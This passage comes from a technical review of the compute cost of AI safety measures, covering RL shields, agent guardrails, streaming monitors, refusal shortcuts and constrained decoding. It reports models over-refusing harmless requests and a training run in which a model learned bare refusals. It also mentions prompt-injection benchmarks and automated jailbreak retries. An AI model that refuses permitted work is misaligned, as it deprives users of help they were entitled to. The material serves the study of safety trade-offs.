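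They trained each agent for 270,000 steps and plotted results against steps because, as in the maze, shielded games last longer. Every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. They then played 1,000 games with each trained agent, with and without a shield. The table shows the wins for agents that earned rewards for cutting off the rival snake. "Penalties" means the agent lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked.

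| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the final games were played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one won most often. Agents that trained with a shield had never experienced the crashes it prevented, so they had little reason to avoid the actions that cause them. Penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty falls on an action that *could* lead to a crash several moves later, which makes the danger harder to learn.

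All four agents did about equally well when they had a shield in the final games. The difference between 906 and 925 wins is small enough to be chance. The shield therefore raised rewards during training but did not produce a clearly better agent, and a developer who wants the safe behaviour has to keep running it after training.

The learning curves also leave out the shield's running time, which could be substantial. If the snake reached a crossing every five steps and each computation took half a second, 270,000 steps would need 7.5 hours of shield computation. (Both figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.)

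Carr and colleagues had more success by removing the shield gradually. They trained agents with the shield for 1,000 episodes and then applied it with decreasing probability. Averaged over the six tasks, these agents broke the safety rule 27 times during training and 5 times afterwards. Agents that never had a shield broke it 3,153 and 1,023 times, and agents that lost the shield suddenly broke it 1,867 and 502 times. The gradual method probably works because the agent experiences a few bad outcomes while the shield still prevents most of them. It would suit a simulator better than a real robot, since some violations still occur.

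### Useless actions and rewarding ones

An action mask can also remove invalid actions, such as illegal moves in a board game. Masking these can't rule out a good policy, because the game doesn't allow them anyway. Unsafe actions are different because some of them earn rewards, like the rover's gamble on its fuel. Politowicz and colleagues mention a study by Huang and Ontañón of invalid action masking, among other work on removing actions, and point out that none of it analyses safety. A speed-up from masking invalid actions is therefore weak evidence that masking unsafe actions will save compute.

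*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example of a shield that blocks too much. The agent's expected cost must be at most 0.5. The best policy within this limit takes a risky action half the time, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5. A classic shield would block the risky action completely, so the agent could never find this policy.

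Their alternative gives the agent a risk budget and allows risky actions as long as the expected total cost stays within it. The method needs no model of the environment, but it trains a separate network to estimate future costs, and the safety guarantee depends on how accurate this network is. If its error is at most $\Delta$, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, which is large compared with the budgets of 5 or 10 in their experiments.

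Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. It mostly stayed within the cost limit, but on the two tasks that required steering around hazards to a goal, some less safe methods earned more reward. The method trains a second set of networks alongside the main one and uses part of its exploration to improve the cost estimates. This suggests each training step takes considerably more compute than in the unshielded algorithm, so comparing the two by number of steps would understate the method's compute use.

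A shield can also start empty and grow from experience. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic action in a table and never let the agent repeat it in the same state. In a grid world with hidden lava, their agent was the only one tested that quickly converged to the best policy. The same algorithm without a shield mostly learned to stand still. The penalty for lava was 1,000 points and the reward for reaching the goal was only 10, so an agent that kept repeating its mistakes scored better by standing still. A smaller penalty might have narrowed the gap between the agents with and without a shield.

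When ten agents shared one table, they converged about ten times faster than ten agents with a table each, which cuts the group's total training by about 90%. But the ten sharing agents still use roughly as much experience in total as one agent learning alone, so a developer who could train a single agent and copy it would save nothing by sharing. The method also relies on the agent being told which action caused the disaster. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using a simulator or human experts for this, and either would take extra resources. They discuss ways to keep the table small and quick to search but don't measure how much compute it takes to use.

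### Guardrails for language-model agents

Software agents built on language models also choose among actions, such as clicking a button or running a command. Blocking an action usually takes more compute for these agents. A classic shield looks up a number that it computed earlier, while a guardrail for a software agent often uses another language model to judge each action. If the guardrail blocks an action, the agent has to write a new one, which the guardrail must also check.

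In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured latency and token use for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their guardrail predicts what an action will change on the screen and how it will affect the rest of the task. If the predicted outcome would break a safety policy, the agent receives an explanation of the problem and revises its action and its plan. The agent itself runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows results on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks that test for harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues give no unit for latency, but it is presumably seconds. The last column shows the tokens divided by the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy.

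| Safeguard | Average tokens | Average latency | Completed safely | Tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133,000 | 78.5 | 22% | 605,000 |
| General safety prompt | 116,000 | 81.6 | 15% | 776,000 |
| Safety policies in the prompt | 142,000 | 79.2 | 14% | 1,014,000 |
| HarmonyGuard (an earlier guardrail) | 159,000 | 234.8 | 23% | 691,000 |
| SafePred | 248,000 | 232.6 | 34% | 730,000 |
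| SafePred with a small guard model | 224,000 | 212.5 | 23% | 972,000 |

Only the general safety prompt reduced the token count, by 13%. It also made the agent less useful, so each safe completion took 28% more tokens than with no safeguard. SafePred raised the token count by 86% and tripled the latency, but because the agent completed more tasks, tokens per safe completion rose by only 21%. To break even on this measure, SafePred would have had to raise safe completions from 22% to 41%, but it reached 34%.

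The extra tokens did improve safety, raising the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies from 87% to 99%. SafePred used about 960,000 additional tokens for each task in which it prevented a violation, which may be worthwhile if the violation would have deleted someone's files.

The token totals mix models of different sizes. The guard model has only 8 billion parameters, so its compute overhead is probably well below the 68% measured in tokens. Training it took 36 GPU-hours, plus the compute that larger models used to write its training examples.

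The result might be better under attack. On WASP, a benchmark in which web pages contain malicious instructions, SafePred raised safe completions from 51.2% to 96.4%, a factor of 1.88. Chen and colleagues give token counts only for OS-Harm, but if token use rose by the same 86% on WASP, the number of tokens per safe completion would be almost unchanged. As with the chatbot guards, the result would be worse if attacks were rarer.

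False alarms use extra compute because each one makes the agent write another action and the guardrail check it. When Chen and colleagues used SafePred to label individual steps from WASP, it flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. If these errors were independent, a harmless task of 20 steps would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. But the guardrail sometimes shortens a run. In one case, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, and SafePred predicted that the next attempt would also achieve nothing and steered the agent to a different approach.

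Restricting the agent's tools is closer to a classic action mask, because it needs no model to judge each action. It can also shorten the prompt, since an agent usually has to read a description of every tool it may use. Suppose an agent has 50 tools with descriptions of 200 tokens each, and its operator removes the 40 that could do harm. The model would then read 240,000 fewer tokens over a run of 30 steps. The server can cache most of those tokens, so the saving in compute would be much smaller than the token count suggests. If a removed tool was the quickest way to do the job, the agent might also need more steps, or fail and leave the user to start again.

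## Refusing and stopping early in language models

A guardrail tends to add work for an agent, because the agent has to find another action when one is blocked. A chatbot, however, can stop writing once it declines a request, and developers can use this to save compute in three ways.

- The model writes a short refusal where it would have written a long harmful answer.
- A monitor reads the answer as the model writes it and stops the model partway through.
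- The system predicts that a refusal is coming and sends a stock message, so the model doesn't have to write the usual apology.

Researchers have measured large compute savings on individual harmful requests. The savings shrink, and sometimes become a net increase in compute, when the comparison includes harmless requests, the reasoning many models now do before refusing, and the longer refusals some developers have come to prefer.

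### Short refusals instead of long answers

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen3.5-9B, a model that accepts images and text, with and without an added safety module. They trained the module, which has about 6 million parameters, on answers that start to go wrong, break off and continue safely. The always-on version influences every token. In the selective version, a recogniser scores the risk after each token and, when the score passes a threshold, switches the module on for at least the next eight tokens.

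Each version answered the same 20 harmful prompts on one H200 chip. The token counts in the table are seconds multiplied by tokens per second. The safety and general scores come from larger sets of benchmarks.

| Version | Seconds per answer | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Safety score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.53 | 32.7 | 246 | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| Always-on module | 5.02 | 13.6 | 68 | 89.41 | 60.44 |
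| Selective module | 8.93 | 20.5 | 183 | 88.88 | 67.64 |

The always-on module cut tokens by 72% and time by 33%. Time fell by less because some steps in every request, such as processing the image, take the same time however long the answer is. The selective module produced 25% fewer tokens than the base model but took 19% longer.

A rough calculation suggests that the selective module added about 2.3 seconds per request. If the base and always-on versions spend the same time on each token, their timings fit a fixed 4.1 seconds per request plus 14 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the selective version's 183 tokens should have taken 6.6 seconds. The extra time was presumably spent checking for risk and switching the module on and off. The recogniser has only 8,194 parameters, so its arithmetic takes almost no time, and better software might remove most of the delay.

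Ma and colleagues say that the shorter answers result from the harmful test set and don't indicate a general reduction. On a harmless request, the selective version would still check every token but would have no long harmful answer to cut short.

It is also unclear how much of the always-on saving came from preventing harm. Ma and colleagues say that the base model often gave detailed unsafe help on these 20 prompts. But their automatic judge rated 95.47% of the base model's answers harmless on the full harmful test set that the prompts came from. Unless the 20 prompts were unusually difficult, most of the saved tokens came from replacing long safe answers with short ones.

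The always-on module saved time on harmful requests but made the model worse at other work. Its general score fell by 7.4 points, and its score on XSTest fell from 90.50 to 81.33. XSTest mixes 200 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Since the module made the model more cautious, most of the new errors were probably refusals of harmless prompts. If all of them were, the model refused about 40 more of the 250 harmless prompts, or one in six.

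### Stopping an answer partway

A streaming monitor leaves the main model alone and reads its output as it appears. The difficulty is that the monitor has to judge unfinished text. Li and colleagues, whose monitor stops harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, show what happens when a moderation model hasn't learned to do this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete answers and then applied it to partial ones. Its macro F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.79, and it stopped 37% of the harmless answers. (An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. Macro F1 averages the scores for harmful and harmless answers.)

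They train their own monitor on labels for individual words as well as whole answers, and require its predictions for single tokens to agree with its prediction for the complete text. This raised macro F1 to between 0.956 and 0.979, depending on the monitor's size. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did as well as the one with 7 billion, which matters for compute because the monitor processes every token of every answer. The smaller monitor would do about 6% as much arithmetic per token as a 27-billion-parameter main model, and the larger one about 26%.

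The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. An operator can choose how many suspicious tokens must accumulate before the monitor intervenes. As Li and colleagues raised this number from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. A higher number also makes the monitor stop answers later, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms saves less compute.

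The guard in *SentGuard* checks the answer after each sentence or part of a sentence. It caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks. Compared with a guard that waits for the complete answer, it saved the 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer mentioned earlier. The saving depended mostly on how long the answer would have been. On BeaverTails, where unsafe answers are roughly 90 tokens long, the guard stopped them after 27% of their length and saved 64 tokens. On WildGuardTest, where they are roughly 470 tokens long, it stopped them after 5% and saved 451 tokens.

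Checking more often uses more compute on every answer that the guard lets through. The average answer in these tests has 160 tokens and needs 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each. The guard works while the main model writes the next sentence, so at ordinary speeds the user waits only 36 milliseconds longer. But the guard's chip is busy for 576 milliseconds, compared with 36 for a single check at the end.

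Suppose the main model writes 80 tokens per second, the two models' chips cost the same, and each chip handles one request at a time. Saving 451 tokens on an unsafe answer then frees 5.6 seconds of the main model's time, while the 15 extra checks on an ordinary answer use 0.54 seconds of the guard's. The guard saves more time than its extra checks use if there is at least one unsafe answer for every 10 ordinary ones. If it saves only 64 tokens per unsafe answer, breaking even takes two unsafe answers for every three ordinary ones. Both proportions are far above the rates of harmful traffic discussed earlier.

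A filter that blocks the prompt would save the compute needed to generate the answer, but it runs before there is an answer to check. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 answers. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Some of the malicious prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions and didn't ask for harmful content. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

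Blocking prompts mostly prevents answers that would have been safe. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five guard models to recognise harmful answers, then showed them only the prompts. More than half of the cases that each guard flagged were safe. If the model would have found a safe way to help, blocking the prompt deprives the user of a useful answer.

Reading part of the answer helps the guards a good deal. After about a third of the tokens, their scores for ranking the rare harmful answers above the rest reached 85–95% of their scores on complete answers. But a monitor that waits this long can save only two-thirds of each harmful answer. If harmful answers are of average length, perfect detection would save 2.4% of the tokens in this collection, before counting the compute the monitor uses. Mishra and colleagues didn't run a monitor from start to finish, so they have no measured saving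 to compare with this upper limit.

### Skipping the stock phrases

Even a short refusal takes some compute, and most refusals are alike. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) describes a detector that predicts refusals from a single step of generation. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The detector compares these probabilities with those from labelled examples and uses the most common label among the three closest. If it predicts a refusal, the system can stop the model and send a fixed message.

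They tested this on about 3,000 conversations, which they sorted into refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings, and everything else. Accuracy ranged from 97.4% for GPT-4o to 99.8% for two reasoning models. They argue that the method would save a lot of compute but don't measure the saving.

Stopping refusals early probably saves little compute, because the model has already processed the prompt and the refusal would have been short. Suppose a service refuses 1% of requests in 50 tokens each, and its average answer is 500 tokens. Cutting off every refusal at the start would save half a token per request, or 0.1% of output. If the detector also mistook 0.2% of ordinary answers for refusals, it would cut another token per request. The operator would then measure three times the saving, but two-thirds of it would come from answers that users should have received.

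Some of the confusions in the experiment would matter to users. Kainan and Zychlinski found ordinary requests close to the refusals when the user had left something out, for example by asking for a translation of "the sentence below" without including a sentence. A helpful model asks for the missing text, while a fixed refusal would leave the user to guess what went wrong.

Cutting off the stock phrases in a refusal slightly reduces the compute that an existing safety measure uses. It doesn't make the model any safer, because the model was already refusing.

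### How the baseline changes the result: SafeDepth

A language model normally passes each token through all its layers. Some methods save compute by letting tokens skip layers, but this can weaken the effects of safety training. *SAFEDEPTH* (Li and Harris, 2026) tries to restore safety while still saving compute. For each token, a small router determines which of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to run and which to replace with a much smaller adapter.

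The router is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to skip layers without changing the model's output much. The second stage starts from prompts that produced unsafe answers. The training program changes which layers run, generates the whole answer again, and keeps the changes that made it safe. Some of these changes restore a skipped layer, while others skip an additional one.

The table compares SafeDepth with the unmodified model and with FlexiDepth, an earlier layer-skipping method. The WildJailbreak requests used here are harmful, and many are disguised. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Work is measured in trillions of operations per request, including those for processing the prompt.

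| Model | Unsafe answers (WildJailbreak) | Tokens (WildJailbreak) | Work (WildJailbreak) | Accuracy (GSM8K) | Work (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 8.33% | 123 | 3.969 | 70.36% | 3.697 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 358 | 7.072 | 65.66% | 3.193 |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 252 | 5.340 | 66.64% | 2.598 |

SafeDepth does better than FlexiDepth on every reported measure. On harmful requests, it uses 24.5% less computation and gives fewer unsafe answers. But on the same requests, it uses 35% more computation than the full-depth model and gives unsafe answers more than three times as often.

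SafeDepth does less work per token than the full-depth model, but it writes about twice as many tokens on harmful requests, so it does more work in total. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the full-depth model's total work corresponds to about 250 tokens, half of them in the prompt. SafeDepth processes about 375 tokens with the same prompts, and its work per token is only about a tenth lower. ShortGPT, which removes 8 of the 32 layers, fell into repetitive loops on 98% of the requests and needed 3.4 times the work of the full-depth model.

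The full-depth model uses so little compute on WildJailbreak because it usually refuses. Li and Harris also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 52% of the requests. Its answers averaged 635 tokens, about five times as many as Llama's. On the mathematics problems, its answers were only 32% longer than Llama's, so a wordier style explains little of the gap. This is fairly good evidence that refusing shortens answers to harmful requests. But Llama also refused 22% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which makes it less useful, while Qwen refused none.

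SafeDepth saves compute on GSM8K even compared with the full-depth model, using 29.7% less in total and 26% less per correct answer. If a service received only GSM8K-style questions and harmful requests, SafeDepth would use less compute overall as long as fewer than 44% of the requests were harmful. An operator with ordinary traffic would probably save compute by switching from the full-depth model to SafeDepth, but the model would be less safe and slightly less accurate.

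The safety training doesn't produce that saving. Li and Harris ran SafeDepth with and without its second stage, the safety stage, on a fixed set of 96 requests. The safety stage increased computation by 4.8% and latency by 4.5%. It also reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 46.80% to 30.21% and false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%. The small increase in computation seems well worth it, but it is not a saving. FlexiDepth is a reasonable baseline for an operator who has already decided to skip layers, and SafeDepth improves on it in both safety and compute. But the version without the safety stage is the right baseline for judging whether safety saves compute.

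### Reasoning before a refusal

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning uses compute even if the answer is a refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives token counts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason about harmful requests. For hate speech, the model wrote an average of 290 tokens of reasoning and 165 tokens of answer. For advice that it isn't qualified to give, such as how to remove a car's driver-assistance system, it averaged 457 tokens of reasoning and 609 of answer. Suppressing the whole answer after this model had finished reasoning would save only 36% of the output tokens on hate speech.

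Much of the reasoning may be unnecessary. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning can fully determine whether a distilled model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked at the rest of the chain in four open models. They generated eight chains of thought for each prompt, cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and had the model write eight final answers from each fragment. They also did this with the complete chain. If a share $q$ of the eight answers are refusals, the disagreement among them is

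$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly.

Average disagreement between answers was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning. For a single fragment, a score of 0.2 means that about 95% of answers agreed. The remaining 80% of the reasoning therefore rarely changed whether the model refused. When Ri and colleagues turned reasoning off, 70–97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. Reasoning didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

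This suggests a saving that none of these studies measured. If the model needed only the first 20% of its reasoning on the hate-speech requests above, stopping there would save 232 of 455 tokens, or about half. The system would need a way to identify which requests it could cut short. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would refuse, using its internal state at the first reasoning token. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other answers, was between 76% and 88%. Even at 88%, a system that acted on the probe might refuse about one in eight of the requests that the model would have answered. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts, so the error rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

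Predicting whether the final answer will be harmful can take longer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which tested seven models, these predictions stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, while predictions on mathematics problems were still improving at 4,000. A monitor could reasonably decide at 1,000 tokens, but a model that reasons for only 300–450 tokens about a harmful request would already have finished reasoning.

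Reasoning models may also use less compute on harmful requests than on others, which leaves less to save. In the training data for *ThinkSafe* (2026), which reasoning models generated, responses to harmless prompts were consistently longer than responses to harmful ones. In the break-even formula, $r$ is then below 1, and each stopped request saves less compute than an average request uses.

Training can also shorten the reasoning, sometimes because the model learns to refuse without reasoning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* reports that a model trained only on harmful prompts gave much shorter responses, because a bare refusal earned the full safety reward. The model also began to refuse harmless prompts. The developers restored the reasoning by adding harmless prompts to the training and rewarding useful answers to them. Judged only by tokens per response, the broken model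 would have looked more efficient than the repaired one.

### Longer refusals

Some developers now deliberately train models to write more than a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that teaches models to explain why they are declining and to suggest safer alternatives. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the training works. Each response receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

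$$r = h \cdot s.$$

(This $r$ is unrelated to the one in the break-even formula.) A dangerous answer gets no reward because $s = 0$. A one-line refusal is safe but gets little reward because $h$ is low. The model can get more reward by giving general information within the safety policy, or by declining and offering something useful instead.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a technical question about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, worded either neutrally or more suspiciously. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the suspicious one in eight words. GPT-5 replied to the neutral version in about 160 words, declining to give the numbers but pointing to the relevant standards and offering to draft a checklist for suppliers.

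The baseline matters in this example too. GPT-5's response is 20 times as long as o3's refusal, but it replaced a detailed technical answer that o3 should not have given. Yuan and colleagues give no token counts, so the average effect is unknown. Suppose a service declines 1% of requests and its average answer has 500 tokens. Replacing 10-token refusals with 210-token responses would add an average of 2 tokens per request, or 0.4% of output.

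The extra words seem to help users. In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give these safe completions. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe completions and 87% of the refusing model's responses as safe. A company that adopts the method probably uses a little more compute in exchange for a better product.

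Safe-completion training also gives up the compute saved by cutting refusals short. A system can replace an apology with a fixed message because apologies are much alike. A safe completion depends on the question, and cutting it off would remove the part that OpenAI trained the model to add.

### False refusals and retries

All these experiments measure the tokens used for a single request, but in real use a person who gets a refusal may ask again. The pyrotechnics example shows how this could remove both the saving and the safety benefit. A user who tried the suspicious wording first would get o3's eight-word refusal, and could then try the neutral wording and get the full answer. The service would then have processed two prompts and written both a refusal and the harmful answer.

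False alarms make retries more likely. *SentGuard* reports that its guard wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe answers, averaged over the five benchmarks. If these stops come halfway through a 160-token answer on average, and every affected user asks again and gets the full answer, the discarded halves add about 6 tokens per safe answer. On WildGuardTest, the guard saved 451 tokens per unsafe answer, so 1.3% of all answers would have to be unsafe to offset this waste. On BeaverTails, it saved only 64 tokens per unsafe answer, which raises the figure to 8.5%. These benchmarks include harmless prompts that look harmful, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use, but unsafe answers would be rarer too.

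Ri and colleagues tested several methods for making reasoning models safer, including some that act during generation and others that retrain the model. Those that reduced harmful answers mostly did so by also refusing more harmless requests. Such a method could look efficient in a test that counts tokens on harmful prompts, while causing more ordinary users to retry their requests.

Attackers may retry far more often than ordinary users because they can automate the attempts. Ma and colleagues ran an automated attack that rewrites a harmful request after each failure. With or without their selective module, the attack succeeded on about 20% of requests at the first attempt and about 25% within ten. For the other three-quarters, the attacker could make all ten attempts without success. Ten refusals at the always-on module's average of 68 tokens would use 680 tokens, nearly three times the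 246 that the base model wrote when it answered once. The refusals would therefore not have saved compute, though they may well have prevented harm.

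## Constrained and speculative decoding

A program that requests data in a fixed format from a language model may have to repeat the request if it can't read the answer. Constrained decoding prevents many of these failures by blocking tokens that would break the format. The checks take time, but the software that runs them (a grammar engine) can save time by filling in text that the format fully determines. Speculative decoding is a separate technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one. It has a safety variant that its developers also describe as faster.

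### How constrained decoding works

Most of the research concerns JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A JSON schema lists the fields the data must contain and the values each may take. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engine enforces a schema.

1. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that it can check quickly. Some engines finish this before the model starts, and others do it as they go.
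2. Before each new token, the engine works out which tokens could come next without making a valid result impossible. This list is the mask.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token, the engine sets the forbidden ones to zero, and the system picks from the rest.
4. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, some engines write it immediately, without asking the model to choose.

Suppose a shop's software needs an answer such as `{"action": "refund", "amount": 40}`, where the action must be `refund` or `reject` and the amount must be a whole number. This answer might take 11 tokens. The model makes only three decisions: which action, which number, and whether to stop after 40 or add more digits. The schema fixes the other eight tokens if the engine also fixes the spacing.

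If each run of the model takes 15 milliseconds, the answer takes 11 runs, or 165 milliseconds, without a constraint. An engine that only masks also needs 11 runs, and if each mask adds 1 millisecond, the total is 176. An engine that skips ahead needs three runs, or 48 milliseconds including the masks. But if it also delays the first token by 140 milliseconds, the total rises to 188, which is slower than using no constraint. For an answer ten times as long, the same engine would take 620 milliseconds, compared with 1,650 without a constraint.

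Skipping ahead saves time but very little arithmetic. The model must still process the fixed tokens, but it can process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt. This saves the most time when a chip serves a single conversation. In a big batch, the chip has to fetch the parameters for the other conversations anyway, so skipping ahead saves less time.

### Format rules and safety rules

A grammar can guarantee that `amount` holds a number, but not that the refund is justified. If the schema includes a free-text field, the model can put harmful advice there and still produce valid JSON. A developer could write a grammar that excludes banned phrases, but the model could express the same ideas in other words. Recognising harmful text usually takes a classifier, which adds the overhead described earlier.

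The two kinds of rule overlap when an agent picks from a fixed list of tools. A schema that leaves out the delete command stops the agent from calling it, much as an action mask would, and takes no more compute than any other format rule. The agent also needs to be able to call no tool at all. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested models on requests that no available tool suited. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, but Mistral-7B did so only 46% of the time, although its tool calls were always valid JSON.

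The speed measurements that follow are for rules about format or program correctness. An operator can't use them to estimate how blocking harmful content in the same way would affect speed.

### Speed by engine

Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas and timed three engines with Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 chip, handling one request at a time. They compared the engines only on schemas that all three could handle, because an engine that supports only simple schemas would otherwise look fast. The table shows medians for two of the collections, function calls and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers.

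| Engine | First token, function calls (s) | Each later token (ms) | First token, Kubernetes (s) | Each later token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.10 | 15.40 | 0.16 | 15.32 |
| Guidance | 0.24 | 6.37 | 0.45 | 9.47 |
| Llamacpp | 0.20 | 29.98 | 0.28 | 28.04 |
| Outlines | 3.65 | 30.33 | 5.55 | 46.10 |

Across five collections, Guidance cut the time per token by 38–60% by skipping ahead. It also delayed the first token, so it was faster overall than the unconstrained model only when answers exceeded about 17 tokens in the function-call collection and about 51 in the Kubernetes collection. The other two engines took 1.7 to 3 times as long per token as unconstrained decoding. Geng and colleagues' claim that constrained decoding can speed up generation by 50% therefore applies to one engine serving one request at a time.

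Verma's results are closer to what a busy service would see. He ran two models on version 0.23 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. He predicted that enforcing JSON would at least halve the speed when eight or more requests ran at once.

| Requests at once | Model | Tokens per second, no constraint | Tokens per second, JSON enforced | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 1,155 | 908 | 1.27 times |
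| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,121 | 1,063 | 1.05 times |
| 32 | Qwen3-8B | 4,387 | 3,685 | 1.19 times |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,460 | 4,156 | 1.07 times |

The slowdown was much smaller than Verma predicted, but the constraint never made generation faster. Older engines computed the mask and ran the model one after the other. Newer ones can compute the mask on an ordinary processor while the AI chip runs the model, so most of the mask work would add no time. Verma thinks this explains his results, but he measured only throughput, so he treats it as a hypothesis.

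### Batches and denominators

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Pre3*, measured much higher overheads for XGrammar, one of the leading engines. They used Llama-3-8B on two H800 chips. With 512 requests in a batch, a step took 92.23 milliseconds without a constraint and 147.64 with XGrammar, which they describe as up to 37.5% higher latency. The difference is 55.41 milliseconds, and its size as a percentage depends on the denominator:

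$$\frac{147.64 - 92.23}{147.64} = 37.5\%, \qquad \frac{147.64 - 92.23}{92.23} = 60.1\%.$$

The first figure is the constraint's share of the constrained time. The second is the increase over the unconstrained time, which is what "higher" normally means and is the slowdown an operator would see after turning the constraint on. The words "up to" are also wrong, since the relative overhead was larger at several smaller batch sizes. The table adds the results for Pre3, the engine that Chen and colleagues propose as a replacement.

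| Batch size | No constraint (ms) | XGrammar (ms) | Overhead | Pre3 (ms) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.38 | 15.19 | 33% | 11.77 | 3% |
| 32 | 21.87 | 43.69 | 100% | 31.12 | 42% |
| 128 | 30.08 | 65.21 | 117% | 45.32 | 51% |
| 512 | 92.23 | 147.64 | 60% | 104.46 | 13% |

At a batch size of 512, Pre3 takes 29% less time than XGrammar and 13% more than unconstrained decoding. It therefore saves compute only for an operator who would otherwise have used the older XGrammar, as with the less compute-intensive guard model in the chatbot example.

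Slowdown factors are easy to misread in a similar way. Verma's factor of 1.27 means each token takes 27% longer, but tokens per second fall by only 21%.

### Complex grammars

Masks take longer to compute when the rules are more complicated. At every step, a simple engine has to test every token in the model's vocabulary against the grammar, and there are about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary and 262,000 in Gemma 3's. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, timed mask computation on a single processor thread. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the XGrammar engine took 26 milliseconds per mask for JSON schemas and 310 for Java, while the LLGuidance engine took 0.07 milliseconds for JSON schemas and 1.35 for Java.

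XGrammar took 26 milliseconds for one mask, longer than the 15 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured for a whole step with 16 requests. The engine's name is evidently not enough to predict the overhead, which also depends on the version, the schema and the number of processor threads.

Li and colleagues' own engine, PSC, sorts the possible states of the grammar into classes in advance and stores a finished mask for each class. It then needs only about 0.002 milliseconds per token for either language. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the preparation takes 28 seconds per JSON schema on average, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for the database language SQL. On a 1-billion-parameter model, PSC saves enough time over LLGuidance to offset its preparation time after about 25 seconds of use for JSON and 47 minutes for SQL. A service that uses one schema all day would easily recover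 the preparation time, but one that receives a new schema with every request might never do so.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, reduce the number of tokens the engine must test. Many tokens are interchangeable to a grammar. For instance, if a C++ program can continue with one variable name, it can usually continue with another. Their tool, CFGZIP, groups such tokens so the engine tests only one from each group. For C++, this shrinks Llama's vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to about 3,100 groups without changing the output.

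They tested CFGZIP with XGrammar2, a newer version of XGrammar, on three models. The hardest grammar was for Bython, a variant of Python with braces and semicolons that models have rarely seen in training. With one request at a time, XGrammar2 alone took 7 to 9 times as long as the unconstrained model, and adding CFGZIP reduced this to 1.2 to 1.3 times. XGrammar2 alone slowed generation much more in batches of eight, because every request in a batch must wait for the slowest mask. Two of the models took about 180 and 220 times as long as without a constraint, and the third didn't finish within 24 hours. With CFGZIP, the three models took 1.3 to 3.1 times as long as without a constraint.

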